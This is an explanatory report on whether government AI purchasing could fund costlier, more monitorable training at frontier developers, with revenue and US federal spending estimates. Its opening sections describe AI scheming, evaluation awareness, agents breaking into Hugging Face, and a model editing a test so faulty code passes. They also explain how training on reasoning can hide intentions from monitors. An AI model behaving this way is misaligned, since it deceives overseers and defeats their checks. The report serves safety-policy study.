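# Government spending as a share of frontier AI developers' revenue, and whether it could pay for costlier training

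## Why governments' share of AI revenue matters for how models are trained

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI unit (formerly xAI). They sell access to these models to consumers, businesses, governments, and programmers whose software uses the models through an interface called an API. Some training methods might make a model safer but also weaker or more expensive to run, so developers competing for customers have a commercial reason to avoid them. One proposal is for governments to buy AI only from developers that use these methods. Whether this would persuade developers to adopt them depends on how much of their revenue comes from governments.

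### Scheming and the written record of a model's reasoning

AI safety researchers say an AI model is *scheming* when it pretends to share its developers' aims while covertly pursuing others. Testing may not reveal this, because a scheming model has reason to behave well whenever it expects to be checked. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, reports that models sometimes recognise that they are being evaluated and that this can change how they act.

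Developers currently have one fairly direct way of noticing a model's bad intentions, which is to read its reasoning. Most leading models are "reasoning models", which write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Korbak and colleagues explain why this text is informative. A transformer, the network design behind nearly all frontier models, passes information upward through a fixed stack of layers. To use a result from a late layer in an earlier one, the model has to write something down and read it back. Any sufficiently long series of steps therefore runs through the text, and planning to deceive people without getting caught probably takes many steps. In practice, models often state bad intentions outright, and the paper lists examples such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage".

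In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI has said that its system for monitoring chains of thought would probably have caught them if it had been running (Davies and Bearman, 2026, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, told Kahn (2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*) that reading the agents' reasoning afterwards was also one of the few ways to work out what had happened. Korbak and colleagues concede that innocent-looking text proves very little if a task is easy enough for a model to do without writing anything down.

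### Training practices that might help, and their price

The simplest practice to describe is to leave the chain of thought alone during training. Developers teach reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the result, and training shifts the model towards whatever scored well. If the grader looks only at the answer, the model gains nothing by making its reasoning look innocent. If the grader also marks down suspicious thoughts, the model can raise its score either by giving up the intention behind them or by no longer writing it down, and the grader cannot tell which happened. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk on the site of the research group FAR.AI, an OpenAI researcher cites work by a colleague, Bowen Baker, which suggests that using a monitor as a grader compromises the monitoring. The Frontier Model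 Forum, an industry body, gives softer advice in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), saying that developers should, all else equal, prefer not to train reasoning to "look nice".

A developer that follows this rule can't reward shorter reasoning, which is cheaper to run, or valid steps, which may help on tasks whose results are hard to check. The rule is also easy to break by mistake, since the same network writes both the reasoning and the answer, and training pressure on one can affect the other. OpenAI once graded its models' reasoning by accident. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the reviewer thought OpenAI's follow-up evidence removed about 80% of the resulting worry. A blanket ban might also forbid a useful kind of training. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes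 rewarding reasoning for being informative about the model's own output, without using a monitor. The reward improved monitorability in each of three test models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor.

Even if nobody has tampered with a model's reasoning, overseers can use it only if they can read it, so keeping it in ordinary language is a separate task. Reasoning can drift away from readable English when the grader scores only answers. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, a post by a co-author of a policy report on the subject, gives the example "glean disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". Design choices can also make reasoning less legible. Engineers can loop a network's internal state through the same layers several times before it writes a word, so that more of the thinking happens in numbers that humans cannot yet interpret. Kahn reported in September 2026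 that OpenAI had built such a loop into part of its Astra model, and that the method considerably reduces the computing each prompt needs. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. Even so, Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI's disclosure of "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models" in GPT-6 Astra.

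Keeping a model's reasoning readable mostly takes extra computing power. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that a smaller model that reasons at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model is also easier to monitor, but it needs more computing each time it is used. The paper calls this extra computing a "monitorability tax", and it may well rise. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that models that predict text better also reason better without writing anything down, and that reinforcement learning can give a model more control over what its reasoning shows. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor as they scale. If they are right, a developer that wants to keep its models' reasoning readable would have to give up some ordinary improvements as well as certain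 architectures.

Both of these practices make scheming easier to see, while limiting the training that sets a model long tasks and rewards only the outcome is meant to prevent it. When a task takes hours and the grader inspects only the end state, the model is rewarded for anything that makes that state look acceptable. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, the report by Delaney, Guest and Araujo behind the post on keeping reasoning monitorable, mentions a model that altered a software test so that faulty code would pass, after writing that it would "fudge" it. A model rewarded for this often enough might learn to satisfy its overseers in appearance only. An older passage reproduced in a LessWrong discussion of *Chain of Thought Monitorability* describes a similar worst case, in which models become misaligned after learning to exploit the reward signal. This argument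 from how the training works is plausible, but it falls well short of showing that a given cut in such training would produce a given drop in scheming.

Reducing outcome-based training would make models less capable, since reasoning models owe much of their ability to it, and customers pay for agents that can finish long jobs. The obvious substitute is process supervision, which rewards good intermediate steps. But those steps are the chain of thought, so a developer that adopts process supervision is training on the text it is supposed to leave alone. Korbak and colleagues treat this as a tradeoff. They can imagine accepting a small loss of monitorability if supervising the reasoning dramatically improved a model's alignment, meaning how closely its aims match those its developers intend. A government that wrote all the practices into one purchasing rule would have to decide which takes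 priority when they conflict.

### Why one developer may not pay alone

Delaney and colleagues describe the difficulty as a coordination problem. Everyone might be better off if all developers kept their models' reasoning readable, but each may give that up for fear that a rival will offer the same performance at a lower price. The fear is reasonable, since Kahn notes that many businesses were already complaining about the cost of the most advanced models when OpenAI adopted its cheaper design. Several experts he spoke to worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

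People inside the companies see the problem too. Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that Pachocki publicly warned against a race towards models that can't be monitored, and notes that he had also co-authored the 2025 position paper asking developers to evaluate and report monitorability. Days later, in *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. A LessWrong commentator's summary of that piece says he is ready to withhold further scaling unilaterally but believes OpenAI cannot do it alone.

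Davies and Bearman would like disclosure to supply some of the missing assurance. If every developer published the same indicators, each could see that the others were still paying for costlier training, and a decline would be embarrassing. Redwood Research, in *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), similarly wants companies to publish how they mean to trade performance against monitorability. But Davies and Bearman acknowledge that Astra is awkward evidence for this approach. OpenAI disclosed the decline, drew heavy criticism, and released the model anyway, because it judged that holding the model back would be worse than the embarrassment.

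### Buying only from developers that comply

A purchasing condition would give developers a financial incentive to meet it. In the plainest version, from the post on keeping reasoning monitorable, governments would tell developers that they will buy a model only if its chain of thought is above some level of monitorability. The post mentions this in passing as one possible incentive, alongside voluntary commitments, regulation and international agreements.

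The broader idea of using procurement to improve AI safety is older and has more backers. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early paper on rules for the most capable models, suggested that governments could drive demand for AI assurance by updating their procurement requirements for high-stakes systems. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) makes the stronger claim that procurement standards already shape how commercial suppliers behave, because suppliers want highly lucrative government contracts. The strength of that argument depends on how lucrative the contracts are compared with the supplier's other sales.

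*'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) describes how a government buyer's preference can become something like a rule. It discusses a US executive order of June 2026 that set up a nominally voluntary process for evaluating frontier models. An agency can make participation a minimum condition for winning a contract. It can also merely score participants higher, which changes bidders' behaviour before anyone announces a mandate, and later turn that advantage into the minimum. Contractors then pass the terms down to their suppliers, so a model developer may face federal requirements without signing a federal contract. This could matter a good deal for a condition on training, since it would put some business customers' spending at stake along with the government's.

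Tillipman has reservations about this power. The order rests on a classified benchmark that developers, courts and Congress may never be able to examine properly. In an earlier article, *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), she called regulation by contract "flexible yet profoundly inadequate". *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which favours outside audits of AI companies, describes procurement as a useful starting point that will not fully address the risks, partly because not all frontier developers sell to government agencies.

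The post raises doubts about trying to preserve readable reasoning, whichever method governments use. If opaque models turn out to be more than perhaps three times as efficient, they "will probably just win out". Preserving readable reasoning for a while could even backfire if the agreement then collapsed and developers rushed to put computing power into the newly permitted designs, causing a sudden jump in capability. The post still leans towards trying, but calls it less of a clear win than it seemed at the start of the project.

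Applying a threshold also requires a measurement. Davies and Bearman audited OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and found that none reports all five indicators they consider necessary, and that the companies' tests differ too much for easy comparison. A buyer can test whether a finished model's reasoning is legible. But to check whether the developer graded that reasoning during training, or how much outcome-only training it did, the buyer would need access to the company's own files, which ordinary purchasing does not give.

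If governments require only that the model they buy be readable, a developer could train one readable model for them and sell a faster, opaque one to everybody else. To affect the developer's main business, the requirement has to cover its other frontier models.

### Government money against commercial money

Suppose governments enforce a condition of that wider kind. A developer that complies keeps its government customers but offers everyone else a weaker or more expensive model. Some of those other customers then leave, buy less or demand lower prices. A developer that refuses loses its government business and keeps the rest. In purely commercial terms, complying makes sense if the developer would lose more government money by refusing than commercial money by complying.

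Whether government purchases could pay for costlier training depends on four quantities. The first is the developer's other revenue, from consumers, businesses and API customers, which a weaker model puts at risk. The second is the government revenue the developer would actually lose without that training. The third is the size of the capability penalty, which might be measured in benchmark points, extra computing or months behind rivals. The fourth is how much spending customers would move elsewhere for a penalty of a given size. A modest government contract could be decisive if the penalty is trivial, but almost any contract would be too small if customers switch at the first sign of a better model.

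If only one developer complies, its customers can leave for a competitor whose model carries no penalty. If all the leading developers comply, most customers have no clearly better alternative, so the same practice costs each company much less. Governments will therefore find it hardest to persuade the first developer with money, because that developer doesn't know whether the others will follow.

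## What frontier developers earn, and from whom

A weaker model would put a developer's commercial revenue at risk. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two largest companies whose main business is selling models, together took in about $27 billion between July and September 2026, a pace of about $108 billion a year. Other reasonable ways of counting give annual totals from $95 billion to $150 billion, mostly because revenue is growing so fast and the two companies treat sales through cloud companies differently.

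### How developers sell access to their models

People who pay for AI themselves mostly buy a monthly subscription to a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users but only a little over 100 million subscribers, according to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*, a Chinese summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. Advertising could bring in revenue from the rest, and OpenAI began testing it in ChatGPT in early 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, found only metered usage and subscriptions in Anthropic's stock-market filing, with no advertising tier.

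Companies buy subscriptions too, usually as "seats" at a monthly price per employee. They also buy access through the API, where the developer charges for the amount of text going in and coming out. An agent that works on a task for hours processes far more text than a person chatting, so the move towards agents favours usage-based sales.

Businesses can also buy a developer's models through a cloud company. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already rent computing power to most large firms, and each runs a marketplace where those firms can add Claude to their bill. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through these marketplaces. The cloud company keeps part of what the customer pays.

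Governments buy in the same ways as businesses, so a split between "business" and "consumer" revenue counts them with companies. Developers also divide their published revenue figures differently. Anthropic divides revenue by how customers pay, separating metered use from the rest, while OpenAI separates businesses from consumers.

### Recognised revenue and run rates

Recognised revenue is what a developer has recorded in its accounts for services delivered in a past period. A run rate scales sales from a recent stretch, often a single month, up to a full year. The two are about the same for a company growing slowly, but for frontier developers they can differ by a factor of two or more. In late May 2026 Anthropic announced annualised revenue of $47 billion, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The quarters in its later filing add up to $19.7 billion of recognised revenue for the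 twelve months to the end of June.

The $47 billion was still a fair description of Anthropic's pace at the time, since second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion comes to $46 billion a year. But it was what Anthropic would earn in a year if nothing changed, and customers who pay by usage can change their spending a good deal in that time. Mills (2026) points out in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that investors in listed companies generally prefer actual revenue.

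The same gap appears at OpenAI. Its third-quarter revenue of $10 billion comes to $40 billion a year, but the company told investors that its annualized revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of September, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Growth accounts for nearly all of the difference. If a business grows by half each quarter, its annualized revenue at the end of a quarter is about a fifth above the quarter's average, which would raise $40 billion to about $49 billion.

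Multiplying the latest quarter's revenue by four uses three completed months and is possible for both companies, but it understates the current pace when revenue is rising.

The growth rate of revenue also depends on the measure. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. Sacra, an investment research firm, estimates that the company's run rate rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion in October, or about 23% in three months. If that is right, much of the third quarter's apparent growth had already happened by the end of June, and the current pace is about half the quarterly figure. OpenAI's growth sped up, from 18% in the second quarter to nearly 50% in the third. Both companies are still growing so fast that any total for the two goes out of date within months.

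### The reseller's cut

In September 2026 several news outlets, including Axios, reported that OpenAI's revenue run rate was about $70 billion. On October 8 Mills of Axios put it at $50 billion. The figures differ because the higher one used Anthropic's way of counting revenue. It came from information OpenAI had shared with investors who wanted a direct comparison with Anthropic.

Suppose a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud company, which keeps, say, $20. Anthropic would record $100 of revenue and list the $20 as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales, so it would record $80 on such a sale. Either way, the developer is left with $80. Francine McKenna, the accounting professor whom Mills consulted, attributes the difference to how each company sees its role in the sale, including who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible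 for delivering the product. Both methods comply with US accounting rules.

The choice changes OpenAI's total by 40%. Nobody outside Anthropic has published a matching figure for Anthropic, but its accounts allow a rough upper limit. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) lists $3.17 billion of spending on sales, marketing and partnerships in the first half of 2026, equal to 19% of revenue. That spending likely includes the cloud companies' cut, though this isn't certain. If it does, the cut is at most 19% of revenue, and probably much less, because the spending also covers salespeople and advertising. Anthropic's third-quarter pace of $68 billion a year would then be at least $55 billion after the cut.

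The money a developer keeps is the better guide to its incentives, because it can't spend the reseller's share. But Anthropic reports revenue before that share is taken out, and outsiders can't subtract it precisely. The most important thing is to count government purchases the same way as total revenue. If an agency buys Claude through Amazon's cloud, its full payment belongs in a comparison with Anthropic's reported revenue. If it buys OpenAI's models through a reseller, usually only OpenAI's share should be compared with OpenAI's revenue.

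The difference will probably matter more from 2027. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft's cloud had held it back, and that Anthropic had shown her how powerful selling through several clouds could be. She expects deals with other clouds to help OpenAI considerably next year. How OpenAI accounts for those deals will affect how fast its revenue appears to grow.

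### Anthropic's customers

Anthropic made its first commercial sales in 2023, when its revenue was $41 million. Revenue rose to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Rijo. The prospectus the company filed in October, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), was the first detailed public account of its finances, and Nolan reports that it showed revenue of $16.3 billion for the first six months of 2026. An amended version filed a week later added the third quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives that quarter's revenue as $16.96 billion, more than in the whole first half and about twelve times the figure a year earlier. The interim accounts are unaudited, but they are better evidence than anything public about OpenAI because they are part of a securities filing.

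Usage-based sales supplied 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue, or about $13 billion. Franzen adds that much of the company's revenue comes without any long-term commitment. Usage-based customers can switch to another company's model without waiting for a contract to expire, so this revenue could drop quickly if Anthropic's models fell behind. Anthropic's costs are much less flexible. It has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and some of those contracts require it to pay for capacity it doesn't use.

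In the year to the end of September, more than 11,900 Anthropic customers each brought in at least $100,000, more than 1,900 at least $1 million, and about 250 at least $10 million. The top 250 must therefore have brought in at least $2.5 billion in total. Anthropic sells subscriptions to individuals, so 杨's statement that it has no consumer business can't be quite right. But 80% of its sales are metered, so consumers probably matter much less to it than they do to OpenAI.

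Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. They spent $8.3 billion in total, an average of $1.7 billion each over that period, so a government would have to spend more than $2 billion a year with Anthropic to match that average.

Anthropic reports "net revenue retention" of about 900%, which means that customers it already had a year earlier now bring in around nine times as much revenue. Its large customers still have room to buy more. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, notes that half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, and that these customers spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on it in the third quarter.

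Anthropic may lose some of its revenue whatever it does about training. It estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who were breaking its policies or terms of service. Fried reports that some outside experts attribute much of this to distillation, in which a rival queries a model a huge number of times and trains its own model on the answers. A developer that enforces its rules would lose this money anyway, so it is odd to count it among the sales that a weaker model would put at risk. The amount is too small to change the overall picture.

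### OpenAI's customers

OpenAI is still a private company, so its figures come from investor calls, leaked documents and executives' remarks, which agree fairly well. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) carries a Bloomberg report that third-quarter revenue reached $10 billion for the first time, nearly three times the figure a year earlier, according to a person familiar with the matter. The Wall Street Journal saw documents on the same results, and Friar gave the same total. The Bloomberg report attributes the growth to new models, aggressive price cuts and a greater focus on agents.

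Friar said that business customers and consumers now each supply half of OpenAI's revenue. She also said that business revenue had doubled since the second quarter and that consumer sales had risen by 20%. Combined with the quarterly totals of $6.7 billion and $10 billion, those growth rates imply that business revenue rose from about $2.5 billion to $4.9 billion and consumer revenue from about $4.3 billion to $5.1 billion. The business share was therefore 49%, close to the half she reported.

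Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, gives a slightly different account, in which businesses had moved clearly past half of revenue after starting the year roughly level with consumers. This doesn't fit Friar's growth rates, which imply a business share of only about 37% in the second quarter. Either businesses were well behind until the summer or those growth rates are wrong. If "doubled" was loose and the true increase was between 90% and 110%, the business share in the third quarter would be between 46% and 53%, so an even split is the safest reading.

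OpenAI's consumer revenue of $5.1 billion a quarter comes to about $17 a month for each of its 100 million subscribers, if advertising brought in little. Someone who pays for a chatbot to help with letters and recipes may not notice a small drop in ability, or may stay out of habit, while a company running agents all day can measure which model finishes more tasks. OpenAI's mix of consumer and business revenue might therefore make it less exposed to a capability penalty than Anthropic is. But business customers produced about three-quarters of OpenAI's growth in the third quarter, so that mix is changing quickly.

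### SpaceX, Google, Microsoft and Meta

SpaceX's AI segment, which makes the Grok models, earned $3.2 billion in 2025, out of $18.7 billion for the whole company, according to Via Satellite's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company’s Financials* (2026). Much of the segment's revenue was probably not payment for AI models, because xAI merged with the social network X in March 2025 and the segment presumably includes X's advertising, subscriptions and data sales. SpaceX's filing also listed making money from its consumer AI platform among its growth strategies, which suggests that it wasn't yet earning much that way.

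The segment has since gained a very large customer, Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, describes an agreement in SpaceX's prospectus under which Anthropic rents computing power for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. That is $15 billion a year, nearly five times what the AI segment earned in 2025. Fried reports that Anthropic now expects the payments to reach $3.1 billion a month, although either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. If SpaceX books the rent in its AI segment, most of the segment's 2026 revenue could come from a rival developer.

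Adding that to Anthropic's revenue would count the same money twice, because part of what customers pay Anthropic for Claude goes to SpaceX as rent for the machines that run it. The rent also doesn't depend on how good Grok is, so a capability penalty on SpaceX's own models wouldn't directly endanger it. Only sales of Grok belong in the comparison, and there is no public figure for those.

Google raises the same problem on a larger scale. It develops its own Gemini models, resells Claude, rents computing power to Anthropic, and owns a stake in the company. Anthropic has committed to spend about $121 billion on Google's cloud. Google's cloud revenue therefore includes payments for running a competitor's models as well as its own. Much of what Gemini earns isn't visible as AI revenue, because Google builds the model into its search engine and office software, where it may bring in more advertising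 or justify a higher price.

Microsoft sells AI assistants as an addition to its office software and resells other developers' models, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's. One payment can cover the software, the model and the computing, and nobody outside the company can tell how much went to each. Meta gets nearly all its revenue from advertising on its social networks. Its models can raise that revenue by showing users better-chosen posts and advertisements, without any customer paying for a model.

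Governments could still influence the three through purchasing. Google and Microsoft sell a great deal to governments, and a purchasing condition on AI could in principle threaten sales of their other software too. But the government share of Anthropic's or OpenAI's revenue can't be used as an estimate for theirs. If Google's models fell a few months behind, the company could survive more easily because it would still have its search engine. That wealth would also make it easier for Google to turn down a government's money.

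### The combined total

| Developer | Latest recognised revenue | Growth | Who pays | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $17.0 billion, third quarter of 2026 | 47% on the previous quarter; about twelvefold on the year | More than 11,900 customers at $100,000 or more a year, about 250 of them at $10 million or more | Rijo |
| OpenAI | $10 billion, third quarter of 2026 | Nearly 50% on the previous quarter; nearly threefold on the year | About half businesses, half consumers | The Straits Times; 杨 |
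| SpaceX's AI segment | $3.2 billion, all of 2025 | No comparable figure | Probably users and advertisers on X in 2025; Anthropic's rent since then | Via Satellite; Cape Fear Advisors |

Anthropic and OpenAI's combined third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is $108 billion. This total uses a larger measure of revenue for Anthropic than for OpenAI. Using the same measure for both would raise or lower the total, depending on the measure, and using the latest run rates instead of the quarterly figures would raise it.

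| Way of counting | Anthropic | OpenAI | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter times four, as each company counts | $68 billion | $40 billion | $108 billion |
| The same, without resellers' cuts | At least $55 billion | $40 billion | At least $95 billion |
| The same, with resellers' cuts | $68 billion | $56 billion | $124 billion |
| Latest run rates, as each company counts | $80 billion | $50 billion | $130 billion |
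| Latest run rates, with resellers' cuts | $80 billion | $70 billion | $150 billion |

Two of these rows use weak assumptions. The $95 billion figure depends on the guess about where Anthropic records the cloud companies' cut, and the $124 billion figure assumes that the 40% difference in OpenAI's run rate also applies to its revenue for the whole quarter. OpenAI's run rate is for the end of September, and Anthropic's is for the end of October.

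None of these totals is revenue for a calendar year. The companies' recognised revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about $56 billion, so if the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about $83 billion. Annual government budgets and contract totals often cover periods when AI revenue was far lower, so dividing last year's government spending by revenue at this autumn's pace would understate governments' share.

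For comparisons with current government spending, $108 billion is a sensible central figure for the two companies' combined annual revenue, though it is probably a little low by now. At that figure, each $1 billion a year from governments equals about 0.9% of their revenue. The share is 0.7% using the highest total in the table and about 1.1% using the lowest.

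## What the US federal government pays frontier developers

As of late 2026, the US federal government probably pays frontier developers about $700 million a year, but the figure could be as low as $200 million or as high as $2.5 billion. No agency publishes a total. Developers receive far more than the best-known direct contracts commit, which is less than $12 million, and far less than the Pentagon's headline AI budgets, which run to tens of billions.

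### How $200 million became $2 million

Each year the president asks Congress for money, and Congress decides how much to appropriate, or allow agencies to spend. Agencies then sign contracts, many of which have a ceiling, the most the agency may spend. The agency legally commits money in smaller amounts called obligations. It pays as the contractor delivers, and the contractor records the revenue at about the same time. If there is a reseller, it takes a cut of the payment.

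The Pentagon can commit far less to a contract than the value it announces. In June 2025 it announced a $200 million agreement with OpenAI to develop prototype AI systems for military and office work. OpenAI described the $200 million as a ceiling, and Breaking Defense (2025) reported at the time that the Pentagon was obligating just under $2 million. A month later the Pentagon signed similar agreements with Google, Anthropic and AIQ Phase LLC, which was presumably acting for xAI. The notice for Google, reproduced in EnvZone's *Google Public Sector Lands $200M DOD Contract to Develop Frontier AI* (2025), gives a value of $200 million and an obligation of $1,999,998. HigherGov, which republishes federal procurement records, lists the same figures for Anthropic and AIQ Phase. Across the four agreements, the Pentagon had announced $800 million and committed about $8 million.

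The Pentagon could have added money to these agreements later. HigherGov shows that officials last changed OpenAI's on 31 March 2026, when they moved its end date from June 2026 to June 2027 and raised its potential value by one dollar, to $1,999,999. If OpenAI does the work evenly over the two years, it earns about $1 million a year from an agreement that newspapers reported as a $200 million contract. The records for Anthropic and AIQ Phase date from August 2025, so they wouldn't include later additions. Anthropic had little time to receive any, because the Pentagon cancelled its agreement in early 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

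OpenAI also has a little-noticed one-year agreement from October 2025, listed on HigherGov, in which US Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch, obligated $3.5 million for "AI platform training". These five agreements total $11.5 million. The full amount in public records is somewhat higher, because OpenAI also had earlier work with NASA, the Treasury, the Air Force Research Laboratory and Los Alamos National Laboratory.

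### What the big AI budgets buy

The Pentagon's budget request for the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025, was the first to give AI and autonomy their own line, at $13.4 billion. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025) breaks that down into $9.4 billion for aerial drones, $1.7 billion for vessels and other maritime systems, and $734 million for underwater systems. That left about $1.6 billion for everything else, and a frontier developer could have expected only part of it.

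The request for fiscal 2027 is far larger. The *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) from the Department of War, the Trump administration's new name for the Defense Department, lists $102.5 billion for "next generation technology and autonomy". According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, this includes $53.6 billion for drones and $46 billion for what the Pentagon calls a sovereign AI arsenal. The rest, according to the overview, is $2.4 billion for a classified programme and $500 million for projects that use AI in cyber operations, intelligence reports, manufacturing and maintenance. The $500 million most resembles buying AI models to do work, and it is about half a percent of the total.

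Most of the sovereign AI arsenal budget seems to be for computing rather than models. DefenseScoop describes a $29.5 billion plan under the same name to buy supercomputers and build secure data centres. The Department of War says in its overview that it now buys AI chips in scattered clusters as needs arise, and that it wants a system with government-owned infrastructure. That money would go mainly to chipmakers, builders and power suppliers. Developers could still sell licences for the models that run in government data centres. But a developer's normal usage price covers computing as well as the model, so a customer that owns the machines would probably pay the developer much less.

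Congress may not provide all this money. The $102.5 billion is part of a $350 billion request that depends on a reconciliation bill, a budget law separate from the annual spending bills. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* reports that the whole $4.2 billion request for sovereign AI infrastructure relies on that bill, and that the programme had no funding in 2025 or 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that the drone request would raise one small office's budget from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, and that Congress will probably examine it closely.

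Contract records are better evidence than budget requests because they show what agencies agreed to buy. In *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) found 1,743 new federal contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 whose descriptions mentioned AI. Agencies had obligated $7.2 billion under these contracts, or roughly $2.8 billion a year. That was about 8% of the contracts' potential value of $91.8 billion. Defense Department contracts accounted for 98.9% of the potential value.

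Most of the $2.8 billion almost certainly went to companies other than frontier developers. IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026* names the data-analysis company Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC as the firms that dominate total contract value. They mostly sell software and the labour of engineers and consultants who connect systems. The search by description can also count the full value of a consulting contract that mentions AI once, and miss a cloud contract through which an agency buys Claude.

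### Payments that public records miss

When an agency buys a model through a cloud company, the public record usually lists the cloud company or its reseller, and may describe the purchase only as "cloud services". Agencies have many reasons to buy this way, including the cloud contracts they already hold. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) says that agencies building their own tools can use Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud, with approval for sensitive unclassified work. Nearly half of Anthropic's total revenue comes through cloud marketplaces, and the share of its federal revenue that does could well be higher.

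The government can also get models through another company's product. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines intelligence and helps commanders choose targets. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* reports that Maven used Claude during the war with Iran that began in February 2026. The Pentagon wants more than $1.5 billion in fiscal 2027 to give more staff access to Maven, according to PubKGroup's *DoD Wants More Than $2B in Fiscal 2027*, which summarizes DefenseScoop's reporting. If Congress granted the money and a tenth of it were spent on model use, developers would receive $150 million, about thirteen times the obligations in the five direct agreements. The real fraction isn't public, and no federal record would show it, because Palantir's payments to developers are private transactions.

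Even direct payments can be hard to find. The 2025 agreements are "other transaction agreements", a type of award that falls outside the normal federal purchasing rules. Poulson says agencies don't have to report these on USAspending, the main public website for federal awards. They appear in a separate procurement database, but its website now requires a login. The data can also be wrong. Poulson reports that two subcontracts listed under OpenAI's name are fakes that a security researcher inserted to demonstrate a flaw.

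Intelligence agencies keep most of their contracts secret. Poulson reports that Anthropic has worked with the CIA since at least late 2023, but gives no amount. Some secret contracts could be large compared with the public ones, because an agency that processes huge volumes of text may use models far more heavily than an office that drafts memos.

### The end of the one-dollar price

Civilian agencies can mostly buy AI through OneGov, a programme in which the General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates one price for the whole government. In August 2025 GSA (2025) announced that agencies could have ChatGPT for $1 each. The following week GSA (2025) announced a deal for Claude that covered all three branches of government. Reports differ on whether Anthropic charged $1 per agency or per user, but even at $1 for each of the 3.5 million federal employees the AI deals reached, it would have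 collected only $3.5 million. Google charged 47 cents per agency. Denford and colleagues count 441 federal agencies, so Google would have collected $207.27 if all of them had signed up.

These prices attracted users without bringing in revenue, so past federal spending is weak evidence of how much the government values the models. GSA claims that its AI deals have saved about $1.4 billion, or $400 per employee reached. Agencies usually calculate such savings as the list price minus the price paid. Developers therefore gave up at most $1.4 billion in revenue, because they would not have sold as much at full price.

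All three offers were due to end in autumn 2026. OpenAI replaced its deal first, and *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI* (Robles, 2026) describes the change as a move from a flat fee to usage-based pricing. OpenAI says it will waive its usual licence fee of $15 per user per month and charge half price for usage (*Expanding AI access and cyber defense*, 2026). Agencies don't have to spend a minimum amount. They can buy from OpenAI, from resellers or through cloud marketplaces (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*).

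Anthropic kept its one-dollar offer until the end of October and then switched to similar terms. Agencies now get 40% off Claude with no minimum spend, and in the coming months the discount will also apply to purchases through cloud companies. Google hasn't changed its price. *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026) reported in November that the company had extended its 47-cent deal twice. The same deal gives agencies 20% off Google's own cloud services, so Google may make its money on those.

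| Developer | Price in 2025 | Price in December 2026 | Current terms end |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency | No licence fee, half-price usage, no minimum | 31 December 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1 | 40% off, no minimum | No announced date |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | $0.47 per agency, 20% off cloud services | 28 February 2027 |

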